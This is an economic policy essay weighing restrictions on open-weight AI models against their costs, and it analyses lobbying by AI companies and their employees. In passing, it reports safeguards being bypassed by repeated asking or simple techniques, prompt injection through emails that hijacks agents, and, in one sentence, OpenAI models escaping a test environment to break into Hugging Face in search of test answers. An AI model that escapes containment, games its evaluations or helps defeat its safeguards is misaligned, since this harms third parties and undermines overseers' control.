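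A tax on rents need not raise prices further. If the government takes half of the seller's profit, the seller still earns the most by charging $5.50. A tax of $1 per unit would be worse, because the seller would raise its price to $6 and sell 40 units. The tax would bring in $40 but cost users another $21.25 and the seller $42.50. However, it is difficult to work out what counts as rent. If the seller needs $60 of its extra $122.50 to train the next model, only $62.50 is left to tax, and taxing all of it would repay 29% of the users' loss.

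Competition does more for users at less cost to the companies. Going from one closed seller to two reduces the users' loss by $78.75, while the sellers' combined gain falls by only $22.50. The remaining $56.25 comes from customers who can afford the service again. That value doesn't exist until the price falls, so no tax or fund can recover it.

A government that bans a foreign model could therefore pay for a domestic open one. If the replacement were good enough to bring the price back to $2, users would recover the full $218.75 a month, and the public as a whole would gain $96.25 a month before subtracting the cost of the model. The replacement would be worth funding if it cost less than $96.25 a month and did not recreate the danger that led to the ban.

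## Safety: the harm avoided and who is protected

Most of the calculations so far leave out the harm that a restriction might prevent, which is the main public benefit its supporters claim. A woman who owns no shares and never uses AI gets nothing from a rise in Anthropic's value, but she gains if a restriction keeps a thief out of her bank account. Whether people like her gain overall depends on how much harm the restriction prevents and how much they lose from it.

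### Why publication can't be undone

A developer that publishes its weights can no longer monitor users, ban them or switch the model off. AISI notes that the main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can often reverse it. AISI's testers rarely needed to reverse it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got past the refusals by asking again.

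Safeguards can also fail by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change. A licence that forbids misuse doesn't help much, because the publisher can't see who is breaking it.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around the safeguards of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. The techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but an American government test of the previous version also found weak spots. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported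 that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused to build a working attack when the request had no malicious wording. The model also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

### Harm to people outside the market

An external cost falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Attacks on users of the web browser Firefox are an example. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes the code for a security fix some time before the fix reaches users, and an attacker can study the code to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the AI model GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build an attack this way. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. The attacker could read files on a user's computer if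 the user visited a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the preparation and experiments cost over $100,000. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed.

Firefox has about 200 million users. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker spends $1,000 on one such page and it costs 2,000 users $50 each, or $100,000 in total. Z.ai and the businesses that use GLM-5.3 for honest work pay none of this, so they have no financial reason to consider the victims' loss. A rule that prevented the attack would protect Firefox users in every country, including those who own no shares and have never heard of GLM.

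### Marginal risk

The relevant harm is only what open weights add to the harm that closed models, older open models and ordinary hacking tools already make possible. Researchers call this the marginal risk. Suppose criminals would carry out 1,000 break-ins a year without a new open model and 1,150 with it. The marginal harm is 150 break-ins a year, even if the criminals used the new model in 600 of the 1,150. The attack on South Korean banks involved a DeepSeek model, but that alone doesn't show that the attacker would have failed without one.

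Some evidence suggests that open-weight models add little risk of everyday crime. Lawfare describes an attacker with little skill who carried out a hack using two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, by presenting his requests in a way that met very little resistance. Many of the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos finds are ones researchers could already find without such a model, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Transmit Security cites a Google finding that criminals often struggle to build their own capable models and depend on hosted services instead.

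But the same Lawfare article says the attacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine, where no company could notice and ban him. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* reports that criminals are increasingly interested in local open models and predicts that the more advanced gangs will adopt them as standard. SentinelOne sells protection against such gangs, so it may be inclined to see the threat as large.

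The months after GLM-5.3's release were a partial test. In early October Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, wrote that more than a month had passed with little public evidence of change, and that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", then followed, along with more reported hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view but is nervous about it. The wave is hard to interpret because defenders who find and report flaws add to the number of disclosures, as attackers do, and many defenders were using closed models. Özcan and colleagues had also seen no widespread catastrophic misuse by mid-2025, but they warned against treating that as proof of safety, and the models they were writing about were much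 weaker than GLM-5.3.

### How long a restriction helps

Closed models usually reach a given level of skill first. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed model Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. Nobody was defending these networks, so the results are better evidence of the order in which models improve than of how well they would do against a real bank.

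Later estimates are similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by six or seven months in cyber ability. For general ability, the research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

A lag of a few months can still mean a wide gap in skill when the best models are improving quickly. On a test of building attacks against part of the Chrome browser, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview, released two months earlier, at 57.2%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American study, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Both open and closed models have improved since then. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) found that Moonshot's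 next model, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held.

The lag between a closed model and its open equivalent gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Suppose defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month after a new closed model appears. If the equivalent open model is released after five months, attackers can still exploit 59% of the flaws. If a rule delays the release by another three months, 43% are left, about a quarter fewer. The benefit recurs with every new generation of models, but it is only a delay, and it is worth little if defenders don't use the time.

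Finding a software flaw protects people only once the fix is on their devices. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, point out that a large part of real-world harm comes from publicly known flaws that some users haven't patched, and that the fix shows attackers where to look. A hospital with old computers might therefore be worse off after defenders find a flaw until it installs the fix, and it has the most to gain from a longer delay before model weights are released.

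A national rule adds to this delay only if it holds back the best open model. If the best one is Chinese and the best American one is two months behind, stopping the American release gives defenders no extra time. If the American model were two months ahead instead, stopping its release would give them two months.

### The break-even test

A simple calculation gives a sense of how large the risk must be to justify a rule. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. It breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of the attack by one percentage point, for example from 3% to 2%. If the rule can reach only a tenth of the risk, because the rest comes from closed models, foreign releases and copies already in circulation, it must eliminate that whole tenth, and the probability must be at least 10% a year to begin with. In general:

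Lowest probability that justifies the rule = yearly cost ÷ (damage × fraction of the risk the rule removes)

The table applies this to a $100 billion attack. The two larger costs are the low and high ends of Yue's range for what a ban on Chinese models would cost the American economy.

| Yearly cost of the rule | Removes all of the risk | Removes a tenth | Removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 10% | 100% |
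| $3 billion | 3% | 30% | Never breaks even |
| $12 billion | 12% | Never breaks even | Never breaks even |

These figures slightly overstate the ban's cost to the United States, because part of what American users pay would go to American closed developers. A rule can also be justified without preventing any catastrophe, if it reduces losses from ordinary theft and fraud by more than it costs.

The size of the worst case matters more than either adjustment. If open weights could help someone start a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage, a rule costing $1 billion would break even by cutting the yearly probability by a hundredth of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate the chance of such an event that precisely. Two people can therefore do this calculation in good faith and disagree about the result if one is thinking about bank robberies and the other about engineered viruses.

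#### Who has to break even

In the example with one closed seller, a ban costs users $218.75 a month and gives the seller $122.50. The difference, $96.25, is the deadweight loss, so society breaks even if the ban prevents that much harm a month. People who own no shares in the seller get none of its gain. If they are the only users and would suffer all of the harm, the ban must prevent $218.75 of harm a month for them to break even.

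| Market after the ban | Society breaks even at | People without shares break even at |
|---|---|---|
| One closed seller | $96.25 | $218.75 |
| Two closed sellers | $40.00 | $140.00 |
| Three closed sellers | $20.31 | $92.19 |
| One closed seller and a weaker open model | $15.00 | $75.00 |

If the harm a ban prevents falls between the two figures, society as a whole gains but most people lose. For example, if the ban prevents $150 of harm in the first market, society gains $53.75 a month, but people without shares lose $68.75. The government could fix this by taxing the seller $80 and giving the money to the people without shares. They would then be $11.25 better off than before the ban, and the seller would be $42.50 better off.

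People without shares don't all gain or lose equally. Someone who uses no AI benefits from any harm the ban prevents, however little, because the ban costs her nothing unless businesses pass their costs on to her. A freelance programmer who depends on a cheap open model might be worse off overall even if the ban prevented a great deal of crime.

### Defenders use open models too

Opponents of restriction reply that open models prevent harm as well as cause it. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, so AI may help them less than it helps their victims. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made a similar case for releasing GLM-5.3, arguing that smaller security teams and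 developers of free software should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed developers shouldn't control them.

Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 to investigate its break-in is the best-known evidence for this. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026). Closed models had refused to help, but a closed developer can solve that problem by checking who its customers are. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This works for a well-known company that applies in advance, but a school district may not have applied before it discovers an intruder.

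The main argument on the other side is that attackers can adapt faster than defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, says Delangue overstates the defensive benefits, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Saxe grants that attackers will avoid closed models that monitor them, and that they can remove an open model's safeguards and train it further for attack. That weakens the case for publishing the most capable models, though Saxe still wants American companies to publish more, for fear of leaving the market to others.

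The balance may differ between fields. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, and Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries in a July 2026 company statement that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Someone could consistently favour publishing a model that is good at hacking and oppose publishing one good at designing viruses. Ament and colleagues, whose Firefox attack is some of the strongest evidence of danger, make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

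### The risks of relying on a few suppliers

Removing open models would make more businesses depend on a few closed developers. Anthropic and OpenAI already receive 86% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to sort emergency patients, and each supplier's system fails on one day in 1,000. With ten equal suppliers, a failure typically affects 100 hospitals, and nearby hospitals can take the extra patients. With one supplier, failures are a tenth as frequent but affect all 1,000 hospitals at once. The average number of failures per hospital is the same, but relying on one supplier could lead to many more deaths.

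The government can cut off access to a hosted model as easily as a technical fault can. Its June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off two models for customers everywhere. A hospital running its own copy of an open model would not have been affected.

Closed developers can also be the source of an attack. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), two of OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face. They had escaped a test environment and were looking for the answers to OpenAI's tests. A ban on open weights would not have prevented this, and it could have left Hugging Face without the tool it used to respond.

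But open models can still concentrate risk. Sixteen companies hosted DeepSeek-V3 in 2025, which protected customers if one host went down, but all sixteen ran the same weights, so a hidden flaw in the model would have affected them all. Nobody could have corrected every copy, whereas OpenAI can repair a closed model for all its customers in an afternoon. Concentration is therefore a stronger reason to want several independent developers, open or closed, than to want any particular model published.

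### A use ban compared with testing

Criminals would not obey a ban on business use. Amodei argues that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He supports mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

He is right about the main danger, but a ban would do some good. Some criminals rent models from hosts, and a ban on American hosting would slow them down a little by pushing them to foreign hosts or their own machines. A ban would also protect businesses from weaknesses in the models they use. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in an email that trick an AI agent into sending out private data. CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other open models but easier than American closed ones. A security standard for business software could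 deal with that problem without banning the models that met it.

| | Ban on business use of Chinese open models | Mandatory testing, with power to block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Can still download the models | Can't download a blocked model if its developer complies |
| Honest businesses | Lose safe models along with dangerous ones | Lose only models that fail |
| Foreign developers | Can keep publishing | Can ignore the rule unless their own government enforces it |
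| Dangerous closed models | Unaffected | Covered |
| Gain to closed developers | Potentially large | Small unless many open models fail |

Testing breaks even more easily than a ban because it can cost less and remove more of the risk. Suppose a testing system costs $200 million a year and removes 5% of the risk of a $100 billion attack. It breaks even when the chance of an attack is 4% a year. A ban that costs $3 billion and removes 1% of the same risk wouldn't break even if the attack were certain. The $200 million and the 5% and 1% reductions are invented, but a ban that costs fifteen times as much as testing would need to remove far more of the risk to be justified.

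Two voluntary efforts show that testing has to have consequences. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them, and the model broke Firefox that autumn. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, measuring the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reducing it before release (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The published model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. It refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026). The model might have been more dangerous without Moonshot's changes, but an official with the power to block its release would still have had good grounds to consider it.

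That official would have had to be Chinese. Amodei accepts that testing must be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too. Until China cooperates, an American testing rule will mostly hold back American models, which are not the most capable open ones. The White House's voluntary reviews don't yet cover open models, according to The Next Web.

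Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models rather than withdraw from the field. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of safety and performance, and pay only on delivery. At $30 billion over ten years, the plan would cost about as much per year as the low end of Yue's range for a ban. Businesses would get a safer model to build on and other countries could copy the methods behind it, but criminals could still choose a more dangerous Chinese model.

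## When supporters of a rule stand to profit from it

Companies that compete with open models produce much of the evidence that they are dangerous, while much of the praise for them comes from companies that make money from them. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, said the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. People often confuse that charge with two other explanations for why companies support rules.

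### Capture, rivals' costs, and bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His article became the classic statement of "regulatory capture", although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture more narrowly, as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore show more than that the industry benefits. They should explain what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused much of the move.

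Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety rule would have been worth $100 million a year to the public, but lobbying weakens it until it is worth $60 million. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture because the public would still lose if the government repealed the rule. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, observed that a company can profit by raising its competitors' costs, even if they stay in business and its own costs rise too. Unlike a company that cuts its price to drive competitors out, it doesn't have to lose money first. It can do this with or without the government's involvement, for example by supporting a product standard that it can meet more cheaply than its competitors can.

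Suppose buyers want 100 − 10p units of AI service at a price of p dollars, and many small companies selling open models together supply 20(p − 1) units. A large closed developer, whose model is equally good and costs $1 per unit to run, supplies the rest. A rule then requires every seller to test its models. The small companies spread the cost of testing over fewer sales, so it adds 60 cents per unit to their costs and 10 cents to the developer's.

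| | No rule | Tests cost rivals 60¢ and the developer 10¢ | Tests cost everyone 60¢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $2.50 | $2.75 | $3.00 |
| Developer's sales | 45 | 49.5 | 42 |
| Rivals' sales | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| Developer's profit | $67.50 | $81.70 | $58.80 |
| Consumer surplus | $281.30 | $262.80 | $245.00 |

At any given level of sales, the rule raises the price the developer can charge by 40 cents. The developer therefore gains if its own cost rises by less than 40 cents and loses if it rises by more.

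The third idea is that a rule can draw support both from people who believe in it and from people who profit from it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle used the example of American laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the competition. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that bootleggers care most about the details. They would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, because it would reduce demand for their alcohol. Similarly, most environmental groups celebrated in 1977 when Congress required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power station, even those that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty eastern coal celebrated too, because the law took away much of the advantage of clean western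 coal.

A rule can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Suppose a city requires every restaurant to have a second fire exit. Large chains support the rule because their restaurants already have one, and firefighters support it because people die in fires. The rule raises costs for the chains' smaller rivals and has bootleggers and Baptists behind it. But it is capture only if the chains got the city to adopt a rule that serves the public worse than the one it would otherwise have adopted.

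### From profit to motive, and from motive to a bad rule

The usual accusation against a company that supports a restriction has four steps:

1. The company would profit from the rule.
2. It supports the rule.
3. Profit is therefore its reason for supporting the rule.
4. The rule is therefore bad.

Whether the company would profit depends on the details of the rule, since the developer in the table gains from one testing rule and loses from another. Critics also need to check that the company would profit from the specific rule it supports.

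A company that stands to profit from a rule may support it for other reasons. Carpenter and Moss quote a warning from the economist Roger Noll that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. When the government's order took Anthropic's Fable offline in June 2026, one winner was the Chinese developer Zhipu. It released GLM-5.2 a day later, citing the order as evidence that customers can't rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web. Zhipu's gain isn't evidence that it arranged the order. A company can also support a rule for several reasons at once. Its leaders' statements from before they had money at stake are better evidence of their motives than the amount they now stand to gain.

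The weakest step in the argument is to infer that a rule is bad because its supporters have a selfish motive. Seat belt makers profit when the government requires seat belts, but the belts still save lives. The economist Sam Peltzman accepts that a rule can benefit the public overall and still favour large companies (summarised in Conversable Economist, 2022). His examples are American drug approval, whose costs large firms can handle better than small ones, and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to leave the market.

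A conflict of interest justifies giving the company's word less weight. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new open model is dangerous, and an independent laboratory then warns that it is. If the laboratory would give that warning for 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, the official should raise her estimate to 66%. If the warning comes from a competitor that would give it for 95% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones, she should raise her estimate to only 34%. The competitor's warning is very weak evidence of danger, but it still raises her estimate slightly, so she shouldn't treat it as evidence that the model is safe.

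She should then look for evidence from people with nothing to sell, such as the government testers at AISI and CAISI. She should also give more weight to a company's statements when they could cost it money. Because supporters who stand to profit from a rule care about its details, people without a stake should decide which models to test, who pays, and whether to exempt models already on the market. A company could sincerely want testing and still prefer a version that exempts its own older models.

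### The open letter of July 24

On Friday, July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Four days earlier, reports had appeared that the administration was reconsidering a ban on Chinese models, though the letter does not mention China. Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. None of them sells access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. That is slightly overstated, because Microsoft resells OpenAI's models and Meta had kept the weights of its Muse Spark models private.

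The signatories argue that open weights let organisations avoid paying frontier-model prices for every task, strengthen competition and give customers control over their data. They add that openness may be one of the best routes to safety, because many outsiders can find and fix a model's weaknesses. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and not to treat ordinary distillation as theft. But in the text that Microsoft published, they also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are difficult to trace. This concession deserves more weight than their praise of open weights because it weakens their own case.

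How a company makes money can help predict its position on open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The original signers of a letter against restrictions fit this pattern, since none of the three leading sellers of closed models was among them. But Axios reports that two of the three, OpenAI and Google, later signed, even though the restrictions could help them.

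OpenAI and Google may have signed to end the criticism of their absence, and both publish some open models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that OpenAI also feared the government would start deciding which models companies can offer. OpenAI had just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Signing committed the two companies to little, because a company that opposes "premature" restrictions can later decide that a particular restriction is not premature.

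### Anthropic's statement of July 27

In a statement published by Anthropic, its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Anthropic therefore can't be accused of supporting a ban for profit, since it opposes one even though it would benefit. That doesn't prove the company is indifferent to profit, because opposing a ban that most of the industry already opposed required little sacrifice. Amodei also asked for three other measures, which could burden open developers too.

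#### Chip controls

Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, because China can't build better models than America's without American chips. These measures could protect closed developers more than a ban on American use would. Under a ban, a company in London could still run the next Kimi, whereas a chip shortage might prevent Moonshot from training it. Masnick, a sharp critic of the statement, objects less to chip controls than to the other measures. He notes in Techdirt (2026) that they are older than this dispute and don't target a particular business model.

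#### Distillation

Amodei argues that distillation lets Chinese developers partly evade the chip controls and come within a few months of the American frontier. Masnick replies that a crackdown on distillation would add nothing to safety, because testing would catch a dangerous model however it was made. This answers the worry about criminals well, but Amodei mainly wants the crackdown to limit the Chinese government's power, and testing models before release would do little to achieve that. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that this reasoning may be correct as American policy but is not a safety argument.

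Critics also think Anthropic is badly placed to complain about copying because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, Axios reports. The settlement makes the company look inconsistent, but it doesn't affect whether the rule would be good. A stronger objection is that a crackdown could restrict models whose developers copied nobody. The two sides are closer on this point than they appear, since the open letter's signatories accept targeted legal action against unlawful copying and Amodei says he wants the same thing.

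#### Mandatory testing

Masnick warns that compulsory testing can turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. Amodei would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but adds that AI companies should not set the capability threshold alone.

The fees might not matter much if the threshold were high. Suppose testing costs $5 million per model. That is an eighth of annual revenue for a developer that earns $40 million, and only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. But if a developer has already spent $100 million on training, the fee would add only 5% to the model's cost.

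The standard for passing probably matters more. A closed developer can point to its monitoring and its power to ban users, while an open developer has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Even officials who applied the same standard to everyone would therefore block more open models than closed ones. The test would be working as intended if open models do more harm, but otherwise the standard would be a barrier to competition. Knowing who proposed the test doesn't help determine which is the case.

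Anthropic's draft bill would restrict most open developers less than the other main proposals would, which suggests that the company isn't trying to use testing against open models. But the bill would also make it harder for the government to block Anthropic's own models, so self-interest could still explain it.

None of this is capture yet by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires policy to have changed. The administration has not banned Chinese models, and Congress has not passed a testing law. Critics could at most accuse the closed developers of attempting capture.

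### The signatories' own interests

If a financial interest were enough to discredit Anthropic's case for testing, it would discredit the open letter as well. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies had signed the letter by early August. Many of them sell chips, computing or products built on open models. Forlini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so users of open models could eventually become Nvidia's main customers. Replit, which sells an AI programming tool, depends on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could apply "some price pressure", which the whole industry would welcome. DoorDash, which also signed, uses Kimi. *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (State of AI, 2026) reports that Amazon signed too, even though it is Anthropic's largest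 investor. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind Pythia, has much less money at stake and is closer to a Baptist.

One of the signatories' requests, that the government expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, could bring some of them money directly. If the government paid for the computing, much of the money would probably go to Nvidia and to cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. The programme might still be worthwhile, but an official should not rely on Nvidia's estimate of how large it needs to be.

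The signatories' claim that open models lower prices fits the evidence that hosts sell access at close to cost. Their claim that openness helps defenders is much less certain, and Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Nvidia would profit if the government believed either claim, so readers can't use its financial interest to judge which one is true.

### Employees who want the option to slow down

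On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Willison counted 1,324 signatures by August 2, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. The employees did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and the text does not mention open weights.

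An employee's equity could give her a reason to support or oppose a slowdown. Investors value AI companies highly because they expect rapid growth, so slower progress could make her shares less valuable. But the companies also spend a great deal to keep up with each other. Suppose two labs each earn $50 billion a year and spend $30 billion of it on training. If one cuts its spending to $10 billion, it saves $20 billion but loses $25 billion of revenue to the other. If both cut, neither loses customers and each is $20 billion better off. Such a lab would refuse to slow down alone but welcome a rule that slowed both. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is about this problem.

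It also matters whether the rule covers open developers. If American labs paused for six months while Moonshot and Z.ai kept working, open models that were four to seven months behind could nearly catch up, and closed developers would lose much of their ability to charge more. An employee who cared only about the value of her shares would oppose that pause and favour one that also bound Chinese developers. The petition's request for an international effort fits this motive, but it fits a sincere fear of dangerous AI equally well, because a pause that China ignored would leave much of the danger in place.

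A copy of the list of signatories saved on the day of publication by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The 267 anonymous signatories gained no public credit by signing, which makes it more likely that they meant it. But asking for tools that the government may never use puts little of anyone's equity at risk, so even a sincere signature does not show that an employee would accept a large loss.

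In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter by that evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Anthropic's employees have more of their wealth tied to frontier AI than Google's do, so a financial motive could explain part of the difference. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, and its chief executive signed, which may have encouraged others. A better test of the financial motive would compare colleagues who do the same job but hold very different amounts of equity because they joined at different times.

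The signatures are even weaker evidence of whether employees want to restrict open weights. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed the petition just after their companies had signed the open letter. Thinking Machines, a start-up, joined an alliance in support of open models on July 27, and the name of its chief scientist, John Schulman, appeared on the petition the next day. The Decoder notes that the signatories don't all agree with one another. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposes regulatory capture. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands, and that he signed because a mechanism invented during a crisis would be a bad one.
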